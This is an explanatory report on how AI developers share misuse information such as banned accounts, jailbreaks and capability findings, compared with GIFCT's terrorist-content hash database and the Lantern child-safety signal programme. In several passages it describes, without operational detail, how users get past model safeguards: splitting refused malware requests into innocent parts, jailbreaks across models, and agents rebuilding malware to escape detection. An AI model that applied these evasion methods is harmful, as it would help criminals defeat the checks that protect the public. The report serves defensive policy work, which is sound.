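# Sharing misuse information between AI developers, and whether it can support warnings about catastrophic risk

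## What is misuse information, and why would one AI company's warning help another?

Misuse information is what an AI developer learns about who abuses its models, how they got past the safeguards, and what the model did for them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers sell access to chatbots and coding agents to almost anyone who opens an account, and some customers want help with malware, fraud or propaganda. The developers employ investigators to find these customers. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes the usual routine: detect suspicious activity, investigate it, identify who is behind it where the evidence allows, ban the accounts, and use the findings to strengthen the safeguards. Anthropic analyzed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, counting only cases with enough detail to study.

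A company can ban a user only from its own service, so developers have a reason to warn one another. In 2023, the White House obtained voluntary commitments from leading developers. The text, quoted in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), describes a forum where companies would share information on new capabilities and on threats "such as attempts to circumvent safeguards". The Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, began work that July. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* (March 2025) reports that all FMF members had signed an agreement to share such information. Social media platforms already ran a comparable scheme for terrorist videos, in which they recognise copies by their hashes, short strings computed from a file.

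Most of the abuse that investigators describe publicly is ordinary crime and espionage. It is harder to say whether developers could use the same channels to warn each other that someone is preparing a mass-casualty attack, or that a model is acting dangerously on its own.

### One customer, two companies

In a hypothetical case, a man pays for an account with Company A and asks its model for a program that steals saved passwords from web browsers. The model refuses, so he asks for the parts one at a time. The model helps with most of them, because honest programmers ask the same questions. After a week, an investigator at Company A sees how the parts fit together and closes the account, and that evening the man signs up with Company B.

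Company B sees a new customer with a routine programming question. Company A has a week of context that would change how anyone read that question, which is why its warning would help. The man may also find Company B's safeguards easier to get past. FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests safeguards, ran the same attacks on four leading models, looking for a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model so that its safeguards fail) that covered a whole category of dangerous requests. It reported in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) that finding one cost about $58 on the weakest model, while more than $14,000 of searching found none on the two strongest.

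Real cases look much like the invented one. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking operator who ran several accounts from behind proxies. The model refused his direct requests for malicious code, so he collected building blocks that he probably assembled elsewhere. OpenAI disabled the accounts and shared indicators (data that point to abuse) with industry partners. The same report links a propaganda operation that Anthropic exposed in 2025 to an actor OpenAI had disrupted the year before. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) took this as a sign that the actor had been using both companies' tools. OpenAI credited Anthropic's published report for the connection, so companies can make such matches without private channels, but private channels could be much faster because these public reports tend to come out months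 after the bans. By February 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) was describing a pattern that may be general among threat actors, who use different models at different stages of an operation.

### What the first company could pass on

The narrowest item is an account identifier, such as the email address or payment card the man used to sign up. Company B can search its customer records for it in seconds and close or watch any matching account. The identifier becomes useless once he registers with a new one, which he could do the same evening, but people do reuse them. OpenAI found at least one ChatGPT account whose registration email address had reportedly also sent phishing emails. An identifier can also point to the wrong party. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole an organisation's AI access key and ran attacks with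 it for about three weeks, so a warning that gave only the account behind the key would have identified the victim.

Several weak identifiers together are more useful for tracing an actor than one alone. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* is about rival laboratories that trained their own models on Claude's outputs (adversarial distillation). Anthropic traced the laboratories by combining IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure details, and in some cases partners confirmed seeing the same actors on their own platforms.

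An internet address lets Company B flag sign-ups and sessions from the same connection. Its value falls within days. Mokaddem, Wagener and colleagues (2019), in *Taxonomy driven indicator scoring in MISP threat intelligence platforms*, proposed a formula for the decline, for use on a platform where security teams exchange indicators:

score = base score × (1 − (t/τ)^(1/δ))

Here t is the time since anyone last saw the indicator, τ is the age at which it becomes worthless, and δ sets the shape of the curve. For the address of a hacked web server, they wanted a score that halves after two days and reaches zero after seven. (The printed δ of 0.55 would leave about nine-tenths of the score after two days; halving it by then requires a δ of about 1.8.) For the hash of a malware file, they set τ at two months, with most of the score lost near the end. These settings rest on assumptions about how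 fast internet providers and blocklists react. They had data for phishing links. Among those that expired within a week, half had done so by about the third day. Blocking an old address can also harm an innocent customer to whom the provider has reassigned it.

Most shared indicators never match anything at a given recipient. In *Learning When to Say Goodbye*, Tostes, Ventura and colleagues (2023) studied a company with more than 300,000 employees that held about 14 million indicators. Only 5,789 of them, roughly one in 2,400, ever appeared in its traffic. About 70% of these appeared soon after their creation, while the rest were spread over the whole observation period, some more than a year later. Setting an early expiry date therefore saves a great deal of work but misses a few real cases.

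A prompt pattern is broader. It describes the kind and order of the man's requests without naming him. Company B can search its logs for the same sequence or train a classifier to flag it. The pattern probably lasts for weeks or months, because he has to change how he works, not just where he connects from. But innocent requests can match the pattern and cause false alarms. OpenAI says a meaningful share of threat activity falls in a "gray zone" of requests that could be innocent or abusive depending on context, so its investigators look at behaviour over time. Publicity can also make a pattern less useful. After months of online talk about em-dashes as a mark of machine-written text, one scam network asked ChatGPT to remove them.

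Suppose the man had also found a jailbreak that made Company A's model write the whole program. Company B could try it on its own models the same day and, if it worked, fix the weakness for every user at once, including people nobody has identified. The warning is no longer urgent once Company B has fixed the weakness or replaced the model. A jailbreak also becomes more or less useful to an attacker over time. The Forum has drafted a scale that rates jailbreaks by what they add to existing tools. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* explains that this baseline moves as models improve, so a rating given in 2026 will mean something different in 2028.

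A description of method covers the whole operation, in which the man splits a forbidden program into harmless parts, spreads them over several accounts and joins them on his own machine. Company B can then monitor for accounts that collect such parts, whoever holds them. This sort of knowledge can stay useful for years. *The Pyramid of Pain* (Bianco, 2013), a much-cited blog post on network defence, ranks indicators by how much losing them hurts an attacker. *Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024) restates the principle: the higher up the pyramid a defender can detect activity, the more it burdens the adversary, and tactics and techniques rank above individual pieces of data. Bianco was writing about network intrusions, so applying his ranking to AI accounts is an analogy, but recent evidence supports it. Anthropic reports that a Russian espionage group used AI agents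 to check whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, to rebuild the malware until it escaped detection. A shared file hash for that group's malware might be out of date before the recipient loaded it.

The broadest item is an assessment of a new capability. Company A's testers might find that its next model can write the password stealer and get it past antivirus software with no human help. Company B could then run the same test on its own next model before releasing it. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) suggests that a developer might revise its safety levels or its policy for scaling up models after learning of such a capability. Nothing the man does can make this warning out of date, but it loses its value when most models on the market have the capability and everyone knows it.

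Software can match an account identifier without anyone reading it, but to use a description of a method or an assessment of a capability, Company B needs someone who understands it and has the authority to change something.

### Sharing, reporting and response

Sharing these items with a rival is one of three activities that people often confuse. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes them as follows.

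| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Ongoing | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified the incident |
| Direction | Among many parties | One way, usually from company to authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
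| Actors | Industry, researchers, government | Regulators and oversight bodies | Internal teams and affected parties |

When Company A tells Company B about the jailbreak, it is voluntarily sharing information. If the man's program had disabled a hospital and a law required Company A to notify an authority, the notice would be an incident report. Cutting off his access while the attack was still running would be incident response. A near miss, such as a dangerous request that the model refused, often falls below the threshold for a report, and the Frontier Model Forum argues that voluntary channels suit such cases better.

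The Frontier Model Forum told a workshop at NIST, the US standards institute, in May 2026 that it takes no part in mandatory incident reporting. The Forum has a stake in where the line falls between sharing information and reporting incidents. Its members would bear the burden of any broad duty to report, and its argument for narrow definitions of a reportable incident is also an argument for lighter regulation. The distinction is still useful because it is easy to confuse whether a rival company hears of a danger with whether a government does.

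### Warnings about a person, a weakness or a model

The six items in the invented case give three kinds of warning. The account identifier and internet address are warnings about a person, the jailbreak is a warning about a weakness in safeguards, and the capability assessment is a warning about a model. Prompt patterns and descriptions of method can be either of the first two kinds, depending on whether the recipient uses them to find the man or to stop others from doing the same.

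Each kind of warning has a different problem. A warning about a person contains personal data and may accuse an innocent person. A warning about a weakness is also a set of instructions for anyone who wants to exploit it. A warning about a model usually requires a company to admit a problem with its own product to competitors.

The Frontier Model Forum sorts what its members share into threats, vulnerabilities and capabilities of concern (those that could cause large-scale harm to society), which only roughly match these three kinds. It defines threats as attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or to manipulate them. A paying customer who asks a model plain questions while planning an attack on a city does not obviously fit that definition. Capabilities of concern include "model autonomy", but a finding that a model could act alone is different from news that one has entered systems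 without permission. This report counts both as warnings about a model and calls the second dangerous model behaviour.

### The groundwork claim and its rival

Routine sharing of misuse information could prepare AI companies to warn each other about catastrophic risks. Companies that exchange jailbreaks and details of banned accounts every week learn whom to call. Their lawyers settle what they may say without breaching competition law or giving away trade secrets, and their staff get used to sending warnings and acting on them. The nearest thing to an official statement of this argument is the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a February 2026 update that ends with the aim of building on the existing mechanism to "anticipate and mitigate large-scale risks". The Forum's later brief adds that organisations with existing relationships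 respond better to an incident than those that build them under pressure.

*AI Integrity* (2026) proposes that the US Department of Homeland Security set up a permanent Information Sharing and Analysis Center for AI, modelled on the bodies through which other industries exchange security warnings. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) also favours such a centre, and argues that one institution could do far more than the separate functions in isolation. It adds that developers will keep taking part only if the centre shows them some value. This is another reason to share information about routine abuse, since catastrophic warnings are too rare to keep developers involved, but daily exchanges about jailbreaks might.

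The opposing view is that sharing information about routine misuse does little to prepare companies to warn each other about catastrophic risk, because the two tasks are so different. Routine abuse is frequent and repetitive, so a company can compare today's case with last month's, and a mistake means one customer loses an account. Preparation for a mass-casualty attack may happen only once, look like legitimate biology until late, and match nothing in any database. A model acting on its own has no email address to share with other companies. The warning may also need to go to a government rather than a competitor. The Forum warns that conflating different tools produces mechanisms poorly suited to their function, which could be used to argue against treating misuse sharing as groundwork for catastrophic-risk warnings.

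Habits learned from routine abuse might even make a team worse at catching catastrophic misuse. Tostes and colleagues calculated when it is worth continuing to watch for old indicators. In their data, if missing a match costs less than about 2,150 times the daily cost of watching one indicator, a company should watch none of them. If it costs more than about 10.5 million times that amount, the company should watch all of them indefinitely. The thresholds are specific to one company's traffic, but the reasoning applies generally. A team handling routine abuse is mostly right to discard old indicators, but doing the same for mass-casualty attacks would be a mistake because a missed match could do far more harm.

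Someone could accept part of each claim. A telephone number can be used for any kind of warning, but a legal agreement helps only if its wording covers the warning, and a trained analyst helps only if the new danger resembles those she trained on. The dispute is therefore about which parts of the existing channels would still work for a kind of warning they have never carried.

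## How does GIFCT's shared database work, and what has it achieved?

Social media companies have shared hashes of terrorist material for almost ten years, much longer than AI developers have shared anything comparable. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), a non-profit that four of those companies founded in 2017, runs their shared database. When one platform takes down an execution video, the others can use its hash to look for copies without having to find the video themselves or be sent it.

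### Two kinds of hash

A cryptographic hash identifies one exact file. Any computer that runs the same algorithm (MD5 and SHA-256 are common ones) on the same file gets the same string, but changing a single pixel produces a completely different string. Thorley (2023), then GIFCT's director of technology, explained the trade-off in *Advances in Hashing for Counterterrorism*. Cryptographic hashes are quick to compute and match, take up little space and hardly ever flag the wrong file. But they miss every altered copy, so an uploader can avoid a match by trimming a second from the video.

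A perceptual hash describes roughly what a picture looks like, so similar pictures get similar strings. Suppose an algorithm shrinks each picture to a grid of four squares by four, then writes 1 for every square lighter than the picture's average and 0 for every darker one. Each picture becomes a string of 16 bits. To compare two pictures, a computer counts the positions where their strings differ. Here is an invented frame from a terrorist video, with three other pictures to compare against it:

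| Picture | Hash | Bits that differ from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original frame | 1101 1000 0110 0011 | 0 |
| Same frame, compressed again | 1101 1010 0110 0001 | 2 |
| Same frame, cropped | 1001 1100 1110 0101 | 5 |
| Unrelated news photograph | 0101 1011 0010 1010 | 6 |

A company that accepts up to 2 differing bits as a match finds the compressed copy but misses the cropped one. If it raises the threshold to 5, it finds both. At 6, it also flags the news photograph and may remove an innocent user's post.

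The number of false matches grows quickly with the threshold. Of the 65,536 possible 16-bit strings, 137 lie within 2 bits of the original, 6,885 within 5 and 14,893 within 6. If unrelated pictures produced random strings, they would match this frame 0.2%, 10.5% and 22.7% of the time at those thresholds. Even at 0.2%, every unrelated photograph would match hundreds of items in a database of 400,000, which would make the matches useless. Real perceptual hashes are therefore much longer, and PDQ, the algorithm that GIFCT's members use for images, produces 256 bits. Accidental matches between random strings of that length are extremely rare, although different pictures that look alike can still collide. Each company still has to choose between catching more altered copies and flagging fewer innocent files.

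Thorley wrote that hashes cannot easily be turned back into pictures, but he mentioned signs that AI systems could reverse-engineer some of the algorithms. If so, a leaked database could expose the people who appear in the material, including victims. People often describe hashes as impossible to reverse, and GIFCT's current page on the database does too.

### From a removed video to a match

Suppose a moderator at a video platform finds a film of ISIS fighters killing a prisoner and removes it under her company's own rules. Before sharing its hash, she has to check the film against GIFCT's inclusion rules, which are based on who produced the material and what it shows. ISIS is on the UN Security Council's sanctions list, so its film qualifies. A bystander's phone footage of an attack would not qualify, however gruesome, because the rules cover only material from the perpetrators' side.

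Her company computes the hash from the raw file and uploads it without any user data or link to the platform where the film appeared. She then adds one of GIFCT's four labels for behaviour: recruitment and instruction, graphic violence against defenceless people, glorification of terrorist acts, or imminent credible threat. The right choice is not always obvious. GIFCT (2022) gives the example of the manifesto by the man who attacked a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, that year. It contains both glorification and instruction, so two experts might label it differently.

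After a company uploads the hash, each of the other members decides whether to remove the film from its own platform. A member selects the hashes it wants, using the labels as a guide, and compares them with the files on its service. When it finds a match, it applies its own terms of service. It might delete a supporter's copy of the film but keep a news report that shows a few seconds of it. If its reviewers think the hash is mislabeled or doesn't belong in the database, they can record their disagreement where all the other members can see it. The company that added the hash can then correct or remove it.

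Only member companies that have signed an information-sharing agreement can use the database. Governments have no access. Members do not have to use it, and in 2022 only 12 of the 22 had access.

At least five of the Frontier Model Forum's six members have belonged to GIFCT at some point. Amazon was a member by 2022. Google, Meta and Microsoft were using the database or connecting to it at the end of 2024, according to GIFCT's report for that year. GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026) records that Anthropic joined in 2025. These companies had very different products when they joined, and a company can be a member without matching or contributing hashes.

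### From Paris to Christchurch

*The Rise of Content Cartels* (Douek, 2020) describes how the companies borrowed the method from work against child sexual abuse material. In 2009, Microsoft and the researcher Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA, a perceptual hash for such images. Facebook adopted it in 2010, Twitter in 2011 and Google in 2016, and non-profits in the US and the UK ran the shared hash lists.

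In 2016, executives hesitated to do the same for terrorism. They thought that "terrorist" was a much more contested label than "child abuse", and that some governments would use it against their opponents. One technology officer predicted that governments "would all come knocking" once they heard of a central database. But after the attacks in Paris and Brussels, European Union legislators threatened to legislate if the companies took no voluntary steps. By the end of the year the companies had announced the database, and GIFCT followed in 2017.

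On 15 March 2019, a gunman livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and copies of the video spread across platforms. The inclusion rules at the time covered groups on the UN list, and the gunman belonged to none of them. GIFCT widened the rules that year to include attackers' own footage of their violence. Its members also began to develop the Incident Response Framework, a set of procedures for responding jointly to attacks with a large online element.

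Until a revision in 2025, the framework had three levels. At the lowest, an Incident, members told one another what was happening through a central communications channel but shared no hashes. A Content Incident applied when the attackers had released photographs, audio or text showing the violence. The highest level, the Content Incident Protocol, required video by an attacker or accomplice that showed murder or attempted murder. At both upper levels, GIFCT opened the database to hashes of the material, which had to be on a member's platform already or so widely available that it would inevitably get there. GIFCT first activated the protocol on 9 October 2019, when a man livestreamed his attack on a synagogue in Halle, Germany.

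The framework was therefore built for the hours after violence starts. Even its lowest level applied only when related material was circulating online or the event was attracting international news coverage. The framework has given companies practice at contacting one another quickly, but not at warning one another about an attack before it is publicly known.

### Counting hashes and counting harm

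GIFCT publishes counts of the distinct items and the hashes in its database. A distinct item is a cluster of files that look the same, or nearly the same, to a person. One item can have many hashes, so the number of hashes is several times larger.

| | Late 2022 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct images | 280,000 | 330,000 |
| Distinct videos | 90,000 | 78,000 |
| Distinct texts from PDFs | 200 | 200 |
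| All distinct items | 370,000 | 408,000 |
| Hashes | 2.1 million | 2.3 million |

All of these figures are approximate. GIFCT's announcement of its 2025 report, published in May 2026, gives no newer count of items.

GIFCT activated the Incident Response Framework seven times in 2024. Four activations opened hash sharing, after attacks in Perry, Iowa; Levittown, Pennsylvania; Eskişehir, Türkiye; and Volgograd, Russia. The other three, for events in Mumbai, Moscow and Aleppo, led only to an exchange of information. Eleven of the 21 activations between 2019 and 2024 involved no hashes, so members have used the framework to alert one another at least as often as to match files. Activations doubled to 14 in 2025, but GIFCT had by then revised the framework to make it more flexible, so the two years may not be comparable.

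These numbers measure activity, and some don't measure it very well. GIFCT's percentages imply that the number of hashes from a single killing in Udaipur, India, fell from about 216,000 in 2022 to about 121,000 at the end of 2024. Over the same period, the number from Christchurch stayed at about 92,000. Members had been reviewing and deleting hashes they no longer thought useful, so a fall in the count can reflect better upkeep. A rise could mean that members are finding more propaganda, that terrorists are producing more of it, or that uploaders are making new versions to avoid detection.

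The labels give a better idea of what the database is for. About 91% of hashes had a behavioural label at the end of 2024. Of these, 76% were labelled as glorification of terrorist acts, which GIFCT defines as praising or celebrating attacks after they happen. 17% were labelled as graphic violence, and only about 2% as an imminent credible threat. Even that last label covers public posts, which are easier to find than a plan someone is trying to hide.

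To show that the database reduces harm, GIFCT would need to know how many copies members found through the database but would have missed with their own systems, and how many people would have watched those copies. Thorley acknowledged that reporting the number of hashes was only a start and that GIFCT had to measure the effect on its mission and on human rights. A 2021 human rights assessment had already recommended that GIFCT work with outsiders on ways to measure how members use the database. By late 2022, GIFCT had listed that recommendation for further consideration in 2023.

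The best-known evidence that GIFCT has had an effect comes from the Halle attack. Douek notes that people credited GIFCT's greater capacity with stopping the video from going viral as the Christchurch video had. This is encouraging, but it compares only two attacks, and the platforms were also under heavy pressure to improve their own detection in the seven months between them. GIFCT's 2024 report also quotes Twitch, a streaming platform, as saying that information from other members let it act faster. Twitch is in a position to know, but a testimonial in GIFCT's own annual report is weak evidence.

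The database very likely has some effect, because software can match a known file as soon as someone uploads it, whereas a platform with no record of the file has to wait for a user's complaint or rely on its classifier to detect it. Nobody knows how much this reduces the number of people who see the material, and the effect on recruitment or violence is even harder to estimate.

### Errors that spread

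Companies that share a list also share its mistakes. Douek gives an example from 2008, when the Internet Watch Foundation, which runs the UK's list of child abuse images, added the cover of an album by the rock band Scorpions. Internet providers that applied the list blocked the band's Wikipedia page and temporarily stopped most people in the UK from editing any page on Wikipedia, though nobody at the providers had decided to do so.

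GIFCT responds that each member decides for itself what to do about each match. This is a safeguard if a person looks at the file. But GIFCT lets members decide how to use the hashes, so a small company with few moderators could set its software to delete every match. A person whose post was deleted would probably not know that the deletion was based on another company's judgement.

Members can correct mistakes through feedback, but few of them give any. In 2022, about 34,000 hashes, or 1.63% of the total, had an opinion from anyone besides the company that added them. Reviewers judged that 6% of these, around 2,000 hashes, fell outside the inclusion rules. GIFCT also expressed this as 0.097% of the whole database, but that figure counts every unreviewed hash as correct. The overall error rate is unknown. The 6% may not hold for the whole database because companies may give feedback mostly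 on doubtful cases, and GIFCT itself warned against extrapolating. By the end of 2024, the share of hashes with feedback had risen only to about 2%.

In 2022 GIFCT asked several members to recheck random samples of the hashes they had contributed, which it could not do itself because it has never held the original files. The members reported no significant errors and corrected what they described as a very small number. However, they were checking their own work, and GIFCT did not give an error rate. Some hashes could not be checked because the company had already deleted the original, as privacy law and its own retention policy required.

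Separately that year, a member questioned two hashes, and the company that had added them found that they belonged to a music video with nothing violent, graphic or explicit in it. The company removed them. It then reviewed similar entries and, as a precaution, deleted the hashes for which it no longer had the original.

### Secrecy and bias

CDT (2020), a US digital-rights group, published a letter from civil society organisations to Nicholas Rasmussen, GIFCT's first executive director. The organisations complained of a persistent lack of transparency and of the database's growing scope and use. They also thought that giving governments seats on GIFCT's advisory committee could lead to censorship outside the law, since an official could press for the removal of material that no court had found illegal.

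In December 2020, GIFCT commissioned a human rights assessment from Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a non-profit consultancy, and published it in full the following July. BSR made 47 recommendations. It also reported a widespread view among the people GIFCT works with that the database reflected a wider bias in counterterrorism. GIFCT summarised this view as too much attention to Islamist extremist content and too little to white supremacist content.

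This imbalance comes from the UN sanctions list that supplied the first inclusion rule. The list covers al-Qaeda, ISIS and groups and people linked to them, so a white supremacist group could not qualify through violence alone. Companies chose it partly to avoid defining terrorism themselves, and they adopted the UN's priorities as a result.

The current size of the imbalance is harder to determine. In 2022, 96.56% of the hashes with an ideology label were for Islamist extremism and 1.60% were for white supremacy, but only 0.05% of all hashes, roughly a thousand out of 2.1 million, had such a label. The incident labels give a firmer minimum for the share of far-right material. Material from the far-right attackers in Christchurch, Halle and Buffalo made up about 7% of the database at the end of 2024.

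GIFCT has changed a good deal in response to these criticisms. After a review in 2021, it extended the rules to cover attackers' manifestos, violent extremist groups' branded publications, and links to pages that host listed material. The new rules depend more on what people have done and less on whether the UN has listed them. In 2022 it took over running the database from Meta, adopted a human rights policy, and withdrew access from five non-member companies. It also began to publish the breakdown of labels that much of the criticism above relies on.

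Later reforms did more to change how GIFCT makes decisions. GIFCT asked START, a US research consortium on terrorism, to lead a review of the database, and promised to carry out the recommendations during 2025 (GIFCT, 2025). GIFCT's *2025* (2025), a review of the year, reports that members had elected Discord and Twitch to the Operating Board, which the founding companies had previously kept to themselves. BSR had recommended in 2021 that GIFCT open the board to other members. The Global Network Initiative, a coalition that includes technology companies and human rights groups, now treats GIFCT as something of a model. Its *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* says that technology companies have gained human rights experience through GIFCT that other industries starting to share signals lack.

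The reforms have not solved the basic problem that nobody outside a member company can check whether a file belongs in the database. Giving auditors the files would mean storing and sharing the material that the database exists to suppress. Companies might still be able to let a few trusted reviewers examine a sample on company premises.

### The content cartel argument

Douek makes a broader criticism, calling GIFCT an example of a "content cartel", her term for an arrangement between platforms to remove content or users together without adequate oversight. If a single platform makes bad decisions, people can still go to another. But when several platforms use the same list, a mistaken or abusive entry can affect a speaker on all of them, and each company can blame the others.

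She also argues that such arrangements tend to grow. Companies first agree to cooperate against something so harmful that hardly anyone objects, and they promise to keep the arrangement narrow. Politicians and the public then ask why it does not cover the next problem. Companies went from child abuse images to terrorist material in this way, and when Douek was writing there were already proposals for similar cooperation on foreign influence campaigns, deepfakes and hate speech. Each category was harder to define than the last. Governments encouraged the process because it seemed to get results without legislation, and it suited the companies because acting together made it harder to single one of them out.

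GIFCT's history supports her prediction that the scope would widen, although some of the widening was a response to the complaint about bias. Critics asked for a database that was both narrower and fairer, but it was hard to make the database fairer without adding to it.

Douek accepts that some harms move between platforms and that competition will not fix them, so she does not want companies to stop cooperating. But she wants independent oversight from the beginning, while people still take the objections seriously, because companies have little reason to add it later. AI developers who share misuse information are at about that early stage now.

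### Why hashing worked for these files

Hashing needs content that stays largely the same from one upload to the next. Terrorist propaganda suits it because the uploader wants people to recognise the material. He can crop a video or add a border, but changing it enough to defeat a perceptual hash altogether may also ruin it as propaganda. Coverage also varies by format. Thorley described audio as a gap in 2023, and the database holds only about 200 texts. AI developers can use hashing where their customers upload existing files, and Anthropic does so to detect child sexual abuse material. Hashing is poorly suited to dangerous prompts, because a user can reword one completely and still get the same help.

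The companies also need to agree, at least roughly, that the object is bad. Agreement is nearly universal for child abuse images. GIFCT's members have never settled on one definition of terrorism, so they limit the database to severe material that most of them already agree on, and each applies its own broader policy to the rest. This reduces the database's coverage. Tech Against Terrorism, an initiative that maintains its own hash database, says that lists of terrorist material are small compared with the millions of hashes on child abuse lists, and that context often determines whether a piece of terrorist content breaks a rule.

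Finally, matches have to be quick and easy to check. Software compares a file with the database in a fraction of a second. The company that gets a match has its own copy of the file, so its moderator can watch the video and disagree with whoever listed it, without asking for evidence or trusting a competitor's judgement. A company that receives a warning about an account has nothing comparable to look at, because the person's actions took place on another company's service.

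## What happens when companies share information about people instead of files?

The closest precedent for sharing information about banned AI accounts is Lantern, a programme through which technology companies tell one another about people who sexually exploit children online. The Tech Coalition, an industry group that works against such abuse, announced it in November 2023 after a two-year pilot. Offenders often use several services. An offender may meet a child in a game, move the conversation to a private messaging app and demand money through a payment service, so no single company sees the whole crime.

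### From a banned account to a lead

Suppose a moderator at a gaming company finds that an adult player has been asking children for sexual pictures. Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2023* describes what happens next. She first closes his account under her own company's rules. If he has broken the law, she also reports him to the proper authority (in the US, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, or NCMEC). She can then choose to share a "signal", Lantern's word for any item that might help another company, such as his email address or the username he gave the children for a messaging app.

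Before uploading a signal to Lantern, a company has to review it by hand. The signal must relate to a breach of the company's rules against child sexual exploitation, and sharing it must be lawful, consistent with the company's privacy policy, and necessary and proportionate to the problem. The company adds at least one tag from a common list, and can add others to show which platforms are involved or that it has already reported the case. Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025* describes a stricter procedure for offenders who are children. The uploading company has to take extra care to verify the case, and the signal goes only to the company it directly concerns.

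An investigator at the messaging company searches for the username and finds an account. Before closing it, she has to review what its owner has done on her company's service and find that he broke its rules. The gaming company's ban is not enough. Lantern has no function that closes accounts automatically. Afterwards she can record the outcome and share any new identifiers she found.

This rule protects people from being punished on another company's word, but it also limits what a warning can achieve. If the man registered yesterday, or if the app encrypts messages so that the company cannot read them, the investigator may have good reason to suspect him but no grounds to act. An AI company that receives the name of a banned user would often be in the same position.

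The rule works well when the recipient has evidence of its own. In one case, Twitch shared signals about activity it had already reported to NCMEC. Meta used them to find the Facebook account of a man who appeared to be exploiting several boys. It also found, while investigating, an Instagram account on which he posed as a teenage girl. He was apparently a head coach at a children's football academy in the UK. British police later confirmed they had arrested him, and he was on bail when the Tech Coalition published the case.

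Banks and payment companies can also take part, but only by receiving signals. A payment company sees only a transfer between two adults, so it has little chance of recognising child exploitation without help. During a pilot that began in 2024, these companies used a separate database, and technology companies sent them signals only after confirming that a case had a financial side, such as a payment (Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024*). The pilot's 1,935 signals supported 108 investigations (Tech Coalition's *Annual transparency report 2025*).

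### What Lantern's numbers measure

Companies shared 983,602 signals in 2025, bringing the total since launch to just over two million. They reported the following actions as a result:

| | To end of 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts acted on | 30,989 | 102,082 | 31,504 |
| Pieces of content acted on | 1,293 | 7,048 | 17,778 |
| Web addresses acted on | 389 | 135,077 | 27,646 |

The table excludes actions the uploading company took on its own service, so it comes closer to measuring the benefit of sharing than GIFCT's counts of hashes do. The figures are minimums because companies report outcomes voluntarily, and 26 did so for 2025.

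The number of accounts fell by more than two-thirds between 2024 and 2025, although the number of companies contributing regularly rose from 12 to 23. The Tech Coalition warns that changes from year to year partly reflect how companies process signals and track the results. The figures are therefore weak evidence that Lantern worked especially well at the 2024 peak or became less useful afterwards.

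Very few of the signals identify a person. Only 6,941 of those shared in 2025, about 0.7%, were account information. The rest were web addresses, hashes, keywords and AI prompts. But a link to a file can lead to everyone who posted it, while an email address usually leads to one person. During the pilot, the file-storage company MEGA sent Meta links to abuse material, and Meta's investigation of them led to the removal of more than 10,000 Facebook profiles, pages and Instagram accounts.

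Account information matters most when there is no file to match. It made up 2,283 of the 2,375 signals about grooming in 2025, and 1,173 of the 1,215 about sextortion, in which an offender threatens to publish sexual pictures unless the victim pays or sends more. Like grooming, most misuse of chatbots leaves no file to match.

Account signals have become scarcer each year, and the Tech Coalition is asking companies to share several identifiers for each offender to improve the chance of a match. It also wants companies to prioritize recent events, since older signals often lead to accounts that the recipient has already dealt with. In a Brazilian case, for example, some of Meta's signals matched accounts that Roblox and Discord had already removed. Those matches usefully confirmed the two companies' earlier decisions but did not protect anyone new.

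Much of the work is still manual. Of the 31 companies enrolled at the end of 2025, 22 used Lantern through its user interface, five had connected their own software, and four had not finished setting up access. Manual work would be a serious bottleneck for matching millions of hashes, but it is less of a problem for account signals, which someone has to investigate anyway.

### AI developers in Lantern

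OpenAI was one of 35 Lantern participants by mid-2026, according to Tech Coalition's *Advancing child safety through signal sharing*. Its child safety investigations lead also sits on the Tech Coalition's board. Meta provides ThreatExchange, the platform that holds Lantern's data, and shares signals itself. Microsoft closed Xbox accounts or took other action against them after a Meta warning in 2025. Google took part in the first phase, according to Candid.Technology's *Big tech coalition launches Lantern program to combat CSAM*. All of these companies except OpenAI run large consumer services besides their AI models, and the published cases concern those services.

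A company that belongs to the Tech Coalition has to apply separately to take part in Lantern and sign a legal agreement with the other participants. Stability AI, which makes image generators, and the chipmaker NVIDIA have both joined the coalition, but membership does not give them access to Lantern's signals.

Lantern has so far carried little that an AI developer would learn from its own users. Companies shared 5,641 signals about AI-related material in 2025, up from 327 the year before. Social media companies supplied all the 2025 signals, which were all web addresses, most commonly for services that use AI to undress people in photographs. Companies can also share the prompts people type into AI systems, but the Tech Coalition counts prompts together with keywords, so the number of prompts shared is unclear. The Tech Coalition planned to recruit more AI companies in 2026 and start a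 working group on how they should share and use signals.

### Sharing centres and threat exchanges

Cybersecurity teams have exchanged warnings for much longer. In 1998, a US presidential directive encouraged the industries that run critical infrastructure to set up Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs), and the banks opened one in 1999. When criminals attack a bank, its security team can send the centre the internet addresses and malware the attackers used. Analysts there can remove the bank's name, add what they know from other members and send out a warning. A colour label shows how widely recipients may share it, from red (only the people who received it) to clear (anyone).

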